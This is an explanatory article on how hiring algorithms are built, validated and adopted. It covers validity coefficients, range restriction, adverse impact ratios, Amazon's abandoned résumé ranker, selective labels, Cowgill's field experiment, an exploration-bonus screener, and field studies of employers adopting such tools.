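# Practical barriers to algorithmic systems in human resources, and the frameworks proposed to overcome them

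## How hiring algorithms are built and tested

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or recommends job applicants. Some are statistical models fitted to records of past applicants or employees. Others are general language models, which take in a résumé and a job description and return a rating or a written judgement. Some large employers write their own software, while others buy it from vendors.

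Employers scored applicants long before they had software for it. In an interview with the magazine Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton professors Peter Cappelli and Prasanna Tambe described how a candidate took an ability test and a personality test, went through a structured interview and perhaps did a sample of the work. The hiring manager then weighed the separate scores. A machine-learning model takes in the same material, along with anything else in the application, and returns one number. Cappelli thinks that number may well be the better predictor. It is also much harder to explain.

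### What the software does at each stage

Employers usually hire in five stages: sourcing, screening, assessment, interview and offer. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides the process slightly differently, but its inventory of tools covers all five stages.

In sourcing, the employer gathers a pool of candidates. Software drafts the job advertisement, chooses which people see it, and matches profiles in a database to the vacancy. Screening cuts the pool to a size that staff can handle. A parser extracts skills and job titles from résumés, a short questionnaire removes anyone who lacks a requirement such as a driving licence, and a chatbot may ask the basic questions. Assessment tools try to measure the remaining candidates through personality questionnaires or through games whose play data a model converts into competency scores. At the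 interview stage, applicants record answers to set questions on video, and software rates their words, tone of voice and, in some products, facial expressions. For the offer, employers can buy tools that estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary and package. These stages overlap, and the same résumé-matching program can be used for sourcing at one company and for screening at another.

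Hiring algorithms appeal to employers mainly because they can handle large numbers of applications. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris and colleagues, and many are a poor match. In Britain, 58% of employers reported a rise in unsuitable applicants over the past year, according to *Almost half of employers are upskilling their workers* (2026) by the CIPD, the professional body for personnel staff.

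Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary widely by source. The most useful recent figure comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. The share that lets software score applicants is probably lower, because much of the AI use that respondents described was routine work such as parsing résumés and scheduling interviews. The results are also unweighted and cover only organisations with at least one HR professional, which excludes many small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function over the same winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Vendors report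 much higher figures. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and reported that 52% of employers already used AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

### One model from start to finish

Suppose an insurer hires 300 call-centre agents a year and wants a model to rank the applicants. The work should begin with a job analysis, in which someone watches and interviews agents and records what they do and the skills and knowledge they need. If the insurer skips this step, or buys a product developed for other companies' jobs, the model may rank people on qualities the job does not need.

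The next step is to choose the criterion, the measure of job success that the model is meant to predict. The insurer could use supervisors' ratings, calls resolved per shift, customer satisfaction or months in the job. Tambe argues that organisations find it hard to define a good employee at all, especially where people work in teams. Developers often use turnover data because months in the job are easy to count, but this can be a poor measure of the performance the employer wants, since an agent who stays three years may be mediocre.

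The team then needs a label for each person in its data, the recorded outcome that the model will be trained to reproduce, such as "rated highly" or "left within six months". Many projects get stuck at this step. Cappelli and Tambe report that companies keep performance records and applicants' details in separate datasets, and tend to throw the applicant data away as soon as somebody is hired. Sometimes the manager who controls one dataset will not share it. Even complete records are small, because an employee who quits supplies only one observation about quitting, whereas an online advertiser collects millions of clicks. Supervisors' ratings can also be distorted. Fabris and colleagues cite research in which stereotypes about competence lowered the ratings of women and Black employees. Finally, labels exist only for the people whom the employer hired, a gap that statisticians call selective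 labels.

In training, an algorithm searches for the combination of inputs that best reproduces the labels. A careful team sets some people's records aside and checks the finished model on them, since almost any flexible model will perform well on the data used to train it. Cappelli mentions one surprising input, commuting distance, which has an obvious link to whether people stay but also reflects where people of different races live. With many inputs and few people, a model can fit chance patterns in the data or rely on proxies for race and sex.

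The trained model gives every applicant a score, and the insurer has to choose a cut-off. Recruiters with time for 60 interviews will want a cut-off that lets 60 people through, regardless of the skill level an agent needs according to the job analysis. A cut-off chosen this way can reject capable people, and can do so at very different rates across groups.

Once recruiters have the scores, some will override a low one on a hunch, so the procedure in use is no longer the one the team tested. Others will follow the ranking without opening the application, so nobody catches mistakes in the ranking. The scores also don't help them much when they have to explain a decision. Cappelli gives the example of a promotion in which one employee scored 86 and another 92, and the manager has to explain the difference but cannot.

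The last step is monitoring, which is needed because the job and the mix of applicants change, and because the model's selections determine who appears in the next round of training data. An employer that does not follow up its hires cannot tell whether a model works or when it has stopped working. This lack of follow-up seems to be common. In the SHRM survey, 56% of respondents said that they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) found that only 19% of organisations in Britain measure the return on their recruitment spending.

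### Evidence that a score means something

Validation means gathering evidence that scores from a selection method relate to the requirements of the job or to performance in it. Personnel psychologists distinguish three kinds of evidence. Content evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as when a call centre applicant handles a mock complaint. Construct evidence shows both that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters in the job. Criterion evidence shows statistically that people with higher scores later do better on the criterion, which is the outcome the test is meant to predict.

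A model fitted to hundreds of résumé features is hard to defend on content or construct grounds, because nobody chose the features to sample the work or measure a named trait. Employers usually have to defend it with criterion evidence, which means relying on the validity coefficient, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores have no linear relationship with performance, and a coefficient of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

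An employer can estimate the coefficient in two ways. In a concurrent study, it gives the test to current staff and compares their scores with existing performance records. The insurer could finish one in a few weeks. But its agents already have their jobs, and they differ from applicants in how hard they try and how much they stand to gain by faking, as Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The study also misses agents who did badly and left. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants when they apply and compares the scores with their later performance. This is much closer to how the employer will use the tool, but it takes a year or more. About 80% of the studies in the published reviews of selection methods are concurrent.

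### Range restriction and a benchmark

Neither design includes performance data on applicants the employer rejected. If the employer used the test to decide whom to hire, the people it can study all have fairly high scores, so scores vary less in the study than among applicants. This narrowing, called range restriction, makes a correlation hard to see and the test look like a weaker predictor than it is.

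Statisticians can correct for the narrower range of scores among people hired. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an employer that hires the top half of scorers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.0 among all applicants and 0.60 among those hired, so the correction factor is 1.0/0.60, or about 1.67. With the standard formula, a correlation of 0.20 among those hired then implies a correlation of about 0.32 among all applicants.

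Their paper is about reviewers applying that correction where it does not belong. In a concurrent study, the employees were hired by some other method, perhaps an interview, so the spread of their test scores shrinks only to the extent that test scores correlate with interview ratings. Even if the two correlate at 0.5, about the highest value the team could find between different kinds of method, the spread stays at 0.90 or more of its original size unless the employer was hiring fewer than one applicant in ten. Yet for decades reviewers applied the large correction from predictive studies to every study they had. After Sackett and colleagues removed the unwarranted corrections and added newer data for some methods, many of the familiar estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20. The table compares their results with the figures that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998, which had been cited thousands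 of times.

| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Low end across settings | White–Black gap in mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
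| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness scale | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

The "low end" is the value that a method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten, and the last column is in standard deviations. Results vary widely around the averages. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, have the highest average at 0.42, but Sackett and colleagues would prefer people to read that as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". An employer that dislikes risk might prefer the biographical questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average but a higher low end.

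Oh, Le and Roth dispute the revision, arguing that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can if the old and new methods correlate above 0.70 and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, but they think it implausible that the typical study met those conditions. Later evidence has lowered the best-known figure, the one for cognitive ability tests, even further. Griebe and colleagues pooled 113 studies of these tests from this century and arrived at 0.23, compared with 0.31 in the table.

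Buyers of hiring software can use the table as a benchmark, but its figures are corrected for noise in the performance ratings. A vendor's raw correlation should therefore be lower than the table's figure for an equally good tool. In Griebe's data, the raw average was 0.16. The table also has no figures for newer methods. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for comparable evidence on game-based tests, recorded video interviews and automated text scoring.

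### What a coefficient of 0.3 is worth

A correlation of 0.3 sounds feeble, and in one sense it is: the scores account for 9% of the variation in performance. An employer that can be choosy still gains a good deal from it. Assume that scores follow the normal bell curve, that performance rises with them in a straight line, and that the insurer hires the top tenth of scorers. The people in that top tenth score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean applicant. Their expected advantage in performance is the coefficient times that figure:

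0.3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations.

The average hire would then perform about as well as the applicant at the 70th percentile, but roughly three in ten hires would still do worse than the average applicant. The gain also depends on how many people apply. If the insurer has to hire the top half of scorers, the gain from the same tool is only 0.24 standard deviations.

All of this assumes that the true coefficient is 0.3. If the insurer's study covered only 50 agents, the estimate would be imprecise. This imprecision is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 studies out of 100. Fisher's transformation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is nearly normal. On that scale, 0.3 becomes 0.310, and the standard error is 1/√(50 − 3), or 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back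 gives a range from about 0.02 to 0.53.

At the bottom of that range the tool is nearly useless, and hiring the top tenth would improve performance by only 0.04 standard deviations. At the top, the gain would be 0.94 standard deviations, more than for any method in the table. The insurer cannot tell from its own data where in the range its tool falls. With 500 agents the range would shrink to between 0.22 and 0.38, which is good enough to act on, but few employers have 500 people in one job with usable performance records. A vendor can reach that sample size by pooling data from many clients, but the pooled figure describes the average client, so Cappelli advises employers to test a vendor's algorithm on their own data before they pay for it.

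### Selection rates and adverse impact

Employers also need to know whether the tool rejects some groups more often than others. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 30 of 100 women and 50 of 125 men pass the insurer's screen, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common flag for adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one group. This four-fifths threshold comes from federal guidelines of the 1970s.

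Small samples make this ratio unreliable as well. If two more women had passed the screen, the ratio would have risen to exactly 0.80. Even if the screen treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

An employer calculates the impact ratio without data on job performance and the validity coefficient without data on group membership, so a tool can do well on one and badly on the other. If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, the mean differences that Sackett and colleagues list imply the following impact ratios for Black applicants, first with a cut-off that half of White applicants pass and then with one that a tenth of them pass.

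| Method | Validity | Impact ratio, half pass | Impact ratio, a tenth pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Openness to experience (a personality scale) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The cognitive test predicts performance but has severe adverse impact. The openness scale passes the four-fifths rule at both cut-offs but predicts almost nothing, so an employer that looked only at impact ratios would have no reason to reject it. Ranking people by years of experience is both uninformative and exclusionary. The structured interview passes at the lenient cut-off and fails at the strict one, although the questions and scoring are the same. Adverse impact therefore depends on the cut-off and the applicant pool as well as the tool, so a vendor cannot certify in advance that a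 tool will have none.

For decades employers believed that they had to trade predictive accuracy against a smaller racial gap, because the test with the largest gap also seemed to be the best predictor. The revised estimates weaken that belief. Sackett and colleagues combined six common methods, including a cognitive ability test, and calculated how much validity would fall if the ability test were given no weight. It fell from 0.66 to 0.46 using the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 using the revised ones.

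## Résumé screeners trained on past hiring decisions

Psychologists design a test to measure particular qualities, and every applicant answers the same questions. A résumé screener works from whatever applicants chose to write, and its developers usually take their labels from the employer's past decisions. If recruiters favoured some groups when making those decisions, the model may continue to favour them. People usually cite Amazon's experimental résumé ranker as an example.

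### Amazon's experimental ranker

Almost everything known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five unnamed people familiar with the work. From 2014, a team in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering office, which grew to about a dozen people, built programs to find promising candidates and score them from one to five stars. One of these sources said the company wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those candidates. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

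By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models were not scoring men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral. But many others among the 50,000 terms could also indicate gender, and Dastin's sources said the edits did not rule out new forms of discrimination.

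The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the underlying data, and their results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) likewise gives the lack of useful candidates as part of the reason. The tool therefore seems to have failed on validity as well as adverse impact, though Dastin reports neither a validity coefficient nor a selection rate.

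It is unclear whether any applicant lost a job because of Amazon's tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Later accounts made stronger claims than the Reuters report. Reuters wrote that there was no guarantee against bias, but on the same day Fortune (2018) wrote that the team had decided the bias was impossible to stop. The campaign group Privacy International, in *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*, gives bias as the only reason for the closure. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) makes three claims that are not in the Reuters report: that Amazon trained the model on its own workforce, that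 the model also associated non-white people with failure, and that it made women more likely to be rejected.

The difference between applicants' résumés and employees' résumés matters because Dastin does not say which label the models were trained to predict. A mostly male pool of résumés, a common explanation for the penalty, would be enough to produce it if the models scored people by their resemblance to past applicants. If the label was "was hired", women would also need to have been hired less often than men with otherwise similar résumés. That may well have happened at Amazon, but nobody has confirmed it.

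Amazon kept working on automated screening. One of Dastin's sources said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity. ERE (2022), a recruiting trade publication, described a leaked memo about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation.

### What the records leave out

A developer with better data than Amazon's still has to choose a label, and every label that relies on past hiring has a flaw. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the insurer from the previous section, 600 with call-centre experience and 400 without. Recruiters hire 120 of the experienced applicants and 10 of the inexperienced ones. A year later, supervisors rate 60 of the 120 highly, and 6 of the 10. If the label is whether an applicant was hired, the experienced group has the higher success rate, 20% against 2.5%, but if the label is whether a hired applicant was rated highly, it has the lower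 one, 50% against 60%.

| Label | Whom it covers | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was hired" | All 1,000 applicants | 20% | 2.5% |
| "Was hired and rated highly", everyone else counted as a failure | All 1,000 applicants | 10% | 1.5% |
| "Was rated highly" | The 130 people hired | 50% | 60% |

A model trained to predict who was hired imitates the recruiters. It will rank experienced applicants far higher whether or not they do the job better. Adding job performance to the label barely helps if the developer counts every rejected applicant as a failure, because the recruiters' choices still largely determine the label. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes close equivalents of both labels as common, though its version of the first records who was interviewed instead of who was hired. One attraction of these labels is that the developer can use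 every application on file. The paper cites research finding that such labels tend to produce more bias against racial minorities.

The third label reverses the ranking, but it is based on ten inexperienced people. Nobody knows how the other 390 would have done. If recruiters picked the ten more or less arbitrarily, about 60% of the whole group might have earned a high rating. If recruiters picked them because they sounded unusually good on the telephone, perhaps only 10% of the rest would have earned one, and the rate for the whole group would be 11%. The insurer's files would look the same in both cases, so they show only that between 6 and 396 of the 400 would have succeeded.

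This is the selective-labels problem, and collecting more data of the same kind does not solve it. After ten identical hiring rounds, the insurer would have ratings for 100 inexperienced people and none for the other 3,900. If the recruiters had hired no inexperienced applicants at all, the model would have to extrapolate their prospects from the records of experienced ones.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

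To fill the gap, the insurer needs outcomes for inexperienced people it hired for reasons unrelated to their ability. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that recruiters make some of these hires by accident, because their judgement varies with irrelevant things such as the weather, and two recruiters may treat the same résumé differently.

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate would pass with probability p₁ and the weaker with probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker one, and picks the stronger in only a share q of cases, at most half. The employer then trains an algorithm on the label "received an offer", with everyone else counted as a failure. The average label is q × p₁ for stronger candidates and (1 − q) × p₀ for weaker ones. The algorithm always picks the type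 with the higher average, so it corrects the bias only if

q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀, which is the same as q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose the stronger candidate passes 60% of the time and the weaker 30%. The algorithm then learns to prefer the stronger candidate only if the recruiter picks that candidate more than a third of the time. If the recruiter does so in 40% of cases, the average label is 0.24 for the stronger candidate and 0.18 for the weaker, so the algorithm always picks the stronger candidate and the pass rate rises from 42% to 60%. If the recruiter does so in only 20% of cases, the average labels are 0.12 and 0.24, so the algorithm always picks the weaker candidate and the pass rate falls from 36% to 30%. It does worse than the biased recruiter because the recruiter at least sometimes picked the stronger candidate. The threshold is lower when the candidates differ more in quality.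 If the weaker candidate passed only 10% of the time, it would be about 14%.

This works only if the exceptions are random. If recruiters made them because of something missing from the data, such as a telephone call, the result may not hold. And if interviewers mark one group down harshly enough, no amount of inconsistency at the screening stage will correct the label.

The model also gives reason to doubt the usual test of a screening algorithm, which compares its predictions with past decisions held back from training. A consistently biased recruiter is easy to predict, so the algorithm that copies the bias most closely will score very well on this test. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, adds that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

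A model's weights do not show whom it helps. An algorithm can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalised it more. Similarly, Amazon's tool reportedly penalised the word "women's", but only a comparison with Amazon's recruiters could establish whether women would have done worse under the tool.

### Cowgill's field experiment

Cowgill made such a comparison at a large company that was hiring software engineers in one location. Its developers had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, using the crude label "received an offer". Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged about 800 people whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of them, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The other half went through the usual human screening, as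 did the applicants the algorithm had not flagged. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

About half of the flagged applicants would have had an interview anyway. The draw raised that share by 30 percentage points, adding people whom the algorithm had flagged but the screeners would have rejected. Dividing the rise in offers by the rise in interviews gives these people's success rate. For instance, with 400 people in each half, 120 extra interviews leading to 44 extra offers would mean a rate of 37%, the figure that Cowgill reports.

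They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured. They accepted about 87% of their offers, about 15% above the control group's average (the paper's abstract says 18%), and fewer of them mentioned rival offers when negotiating pay. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The measure was lines of code added and deleted per day, which is crude, although colleagues reviewed each contribution and the company did not reward volume. Cowgill reports that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including people without elite degrees, referrals or previous jobs, and that the algorithm also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. Interviewers rated the algorithm's picks about the same as the screeners' on general aptitude and higher on cultural fit and leadership.

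This is strong evidence because it includes real outcomes for people whom the screeners would have turned away, which old records cannot supply. The evidence for the theory about inconsistency is much weaker. According to the introduction to the March 2020 draft, the largest effects came from applicants whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise is empty, and some comparison figures elsewhere are still placeholders. Cowgill (2026) does not list the study among selected publications or papers under review. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the company had no fixed number of places to fill and made an offer to anyone who passed its interviews.

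### A score with a bonus for uncertainty

Recruiters' accidents are an inefficient way to learn, because nobody aims them at the applicants about whom the employer knows least. Li and colleagues built a screener that seeks those applicants out. They treat hiring as what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to divide money between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. An ordinary supervised model always plays the best machine so far. Theirs adds a bonus to each applicant's score:

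score = predicted chance of being hired if interviewed + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty term grows as an applicant's characteristics differ more from the training data's average, especially on characteristics that rarely vary in that data. The total is an upper confidence bound, roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

Suppose a model considers one yes-or-no characteristic, whether an applicant is changing careers, and the employer has interviewed 500 people, 100 of them career changers. The model gives career changers a 12% chance of being hired and everyone else 20%. Under the formula of Li and colleagues, the bonus is about 0.18 for a career changer and 0.04 for anyone else. Adding the bonus to the estimated chance gives the career changer 0.30 against 0.24, so the career changer gets the interview. If the employer then interviews another 300 career changers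 and the estimates stay the same, the uncertainty about career changers falls. Their bonus drops to 0.07, while the bonus for everyone else rises to 0.07. The career changer now scores 0.19 against 0.27 and no longer gets the interview.

The team tested the idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They trained both models on people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each model then chose as many of the 2018 and early 2019 applicants as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants.

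| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models apparently chose people the company was much more likely to hire, but the supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it. The supervised model also chose more women than the recruiters had, although two thirds of the applicants were men, so training on a mostly male pool does not always produce Amazon's result.

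Part of the increase for Black and Hispanic applicants depended on including their race in the model's inputs. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and estimated quality dropped slightly. They also tried the supervised model with a quota that matched the makeup of interviewees to that of the applicant pool. They estimated that only about 10% of the applicants it selected would be hired, probably because the quota required a fixed number of selections from each batch of 100 applicants, however strong the batch was.

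### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The recruiters' 10% in the table is a count, but the models' 32% and 27% are estimates because many of the people the models chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

The simplest comparison looked only at applicants who had an interview. The team ranked them by each model's score, and by a third score that predicted whom the recruiters would favour. The company hired 17% of those who were in the top half of the supervised model's ranking but not of the recruiters' predicted ranking, and 7% of those in the top half of only the latter. The result for the model with the bonus was similar. The comparison uses observed outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters screened out, and some of those rejections may have been wise.

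The figures in the table come from reweighting. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain profile, each interviewed person with that profile counts as ten. This assumes that recruiters interviewed at least some people of every kind the model would choose, which the team checked. It also assumes that the interviewed and rejected people within a profile were equally good. In the insurer's case, this would mean that the ten inexperienced hires were typical. The assumption is more believable here because the recruiters never met or spoke to applicants and worked from nearly the same information as the model. But they did see some details missing from the data, such as a university's name rather than only its rank.

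The third approach tests that assumption. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more people than one at the 25th. If screeners could spot quality that the data missed, the applicants passed by strict screeners should have done better at interview, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had drawn a lenient screener, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the bonus model and 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction, but with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, it could easily be due to chance. The claim that the models nearly triple the hiring rate therefore depends mainly on the reweighting.

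"Hired" is itself a limited criterion, because it depends on the judgment of the company's own interviewers and the applicant's decision to accept. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings. Neither model visibly learned during the 16 months. Each could update only on people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so the bonus model received no results from most of its own experiments. The evidence that exploration speeds up learning comes from simulations. In one, Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of Black applicants until the company would have hired all of them, and the bonus model detected the change well before the supervised model did.

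### Objections to deliberate exploration

Interviews take skilled employees away from other work. The company in Cowgill's experiment had to expand its interviewing capacity, and the 10% cut-off partly reflected how many extra interviews its staff could manage. The effect of exploration on hiring depends on the method it replaces. Li and colleagues' estimates imply that an employer switching from the supervised model to the exploration bonus would make about five fewer hires per 100 interviews, while one switching from its recruiters would make 17 more. Nearly 40,000 applications produced no visible learning in a test that withheld most of the feedback, so an employer that fills a dozen posts a year may spend money on exploration without ever learning enough to benefit.

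Exploration can also seem unfair because, when interview slots are limited, an applicant with a better predicted chance may lose out to someone whose prediction is less certain. If race is one of the inputs, the bonus also treats people differently because of race, which invites a legal challenge. The version without demographic data avoids that but increases diversity less. Cowgill notes that some people regard deliberate randomisation as taboo. The bonus is not random, though, since the same application and training data always give the same score. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, an applicant's chances already depended on which screener they happened to get. Cowgill's design avoided taking interviews away from anyone by adding extra ones, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies cannot do that for long.

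Managers may refuse to allow such experiments, and Cowgill quotes two economists, Oyer and Schaefer, who asked what manager would let an academic experiment with a firm's hiring. The company in Cowgill's study agreed, but it did not tell its ordinary recruiters, and its database recorded the automatically assigned interviews as a human screener's choice. Cowgill defends the secrecy by arguing that firms routinely hide how a candidate was chosen. The secrecy kept the interviewers' judgements independent, but it also meant that the people taking part had no say in the experiment.

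Employers that will not experiment can still learn something about the applicants they would normally reject by comparing strict and lenient screeners, as Li and colleagues did, or by finding out what became of the people they rejected. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on automated interviews, tracked applicants' later employment, though a job elsewhere reflects another employer's decision and doesn't show how the person would have performed in this one. Comparing screeners works only while people still do the screening. Once an algorithm makes every decision in the same way, lenient screeners no longer let through applicants whom others would reject, so there will be no outcome data for the next model on the kinds of applicants this one rejects.

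## A field study of an employer adopting a selection algorithm

The company in Cowgill's experiment did not tell its ordinary recruiters about the algorithm. An employer that adopts one permanently has to tell them, because recruiters and managers must supply data, read the scores and act on them. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) is one of the most detailed accounts of such a project. It is an ethnography, a study in which researchers watch people at work over a long period. The researchers spent two years studying developers who were building a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers wanted to get the hiring experts "out the loop" so that the model could find patterns in the data without inheriting the experts' beliefs. They ended up with a practice that relied on both the model and the experts.

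### The employer and its vendor

*Hiring Algorithms* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes what appears to be the same project from the employer's side. It calls the employer MultiCo and the vendor NeuroYou. MultiCo was a consumer-goods multinational with almost 200,000 employees. More than 10,000 people a year applied for its 100 graduate trainee posts in Europe. Over seven months from October 2018, the researchers spent 726 hours observing the work around the new system. They sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and interviewed candidates, HR staff, data scientists and NeuroYou employees.

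MultiCo's HR team already removed résumés from selection events and challenged managers who rejected people for poor "cultural fit". The team hoped software would reduce personal bias further. NeuroYou offered to assess more than 150 skills and traits through computer games and recorded video interviews. The games would replace MultiCo's standard online tests. To train the model, HR managers asked more than 350 current trainee candidates and 40 top-performing employees to complete the games and interviews. The model then built a profile of the top performers and gave each new applicant a percentage score for how closely they matched it.

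### Defining a good trainee

Developers who want to leave experts out still need somebody to judge which employees are good. MultiCo picked its top performers by their appraisal scores. Appraisals normally record managers' opinions, so the model's label probably still depended on the human judgement that the company wanted to remove from hiring.

Forty people are also very few to build a profile from. Even if top performers and candidates did not differ on a trait, the averages of a group of 40 and a group of 350 would be at least a third of a standard deviation apart about one time in twenty. Across 150 such traits, seven or eight would look distinctive by chance.

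The pilot found that assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers repeated this finding at every final panel and took it as evidence that assessors were biased. They may have been right, but the top performers may have held different jobs from the ones the trainees were applying for, and the paper does not report how extraverted trainees later performed.

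The lack of an agreed standard caused an open dispute in spring 2019. The manager in charge of the data scientists presented results showing that assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the software worked, while the analytics manager asked whether the assessors were judging candidates well. MultiCo could not settle the dispute from its own records because the rejected candidates had never worked there and the system had been running for less than a year.

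### Records that do not fit the purpose

Coron and Porcher (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, describe a French telecommunications firm with about 90,000 employees, which they call Digix. Unlike MultiCo, which collected new data for its model, Digix tried to use the data it already had. One of the two researchers worked there as a project manager in 2016 and 2017 and observed colleagues without telling them about the research. The paper also uses interviews with two data scientists and more than 230 internal documents, mostly about a system that recommended training courses. The fieldwork is about a decade old, and the evidence on hiring is thinner than the evidence on training.

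Digix had no records of individual employees' skills. Its data scientists found the data from the internal social network very hard to use, and the course catalogue kept changing. For hiring, they had only CVs and job advertisements, so they built a program that compared the words in each. The program could estimate whether a CV resembled an advertisement, but it had no data on which past hires had done well.

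Recruiters who search for candidates outside the company have a different data problem. In a separate study, *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in mid-2020 and analysed the 15 who had the most experience with AI hiring software. One agency founder complained of "a lot of junk data", including duplicate accounts and outdated contact details. Job titles also mean different things at different companies. Websites such as LinkedIn often change what they share with other firms' search tools, and some recruiters said a tool had stopped being useful after a short time. Twelve of the 15 worked in North America, few came from large companies that assess many applicants, and most could not show the researchers their software.

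### Statistics without the job, and the job without statistics

MultiCo's data scientists calculated one rejection threshold from the pilot, and HR planned to apply it to everybody for consistency. This did not work in practice, because the management programme in Germany attracted so many applicants that recruiters could require a match of at least 85%, while the supply programme in Britain could not be so selective. Recruiters began setting different thresholds, making exceptions for language skills or educational background, and letting through people who had missed by a single point. The HR manager worried that this was unfair and asked the data scientists for new thresholds that would hold for the whole recruitment cycle. But the recruiters knew which programmes struggled to fill their places, and a threshold calculated from the pilot data could not reflect that.

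The HR team had trouble with the statistics. One HR professional noticed that the only person to receive an offer for the Spanish sales programme would have failed the algorithm's threshold, and concluded that a candidate's success was unpredictable. One such case is almost no evidence about a tool's validity, because even a good selection method misjudges many candidates, and an offer shows only that the assessors liked the person.

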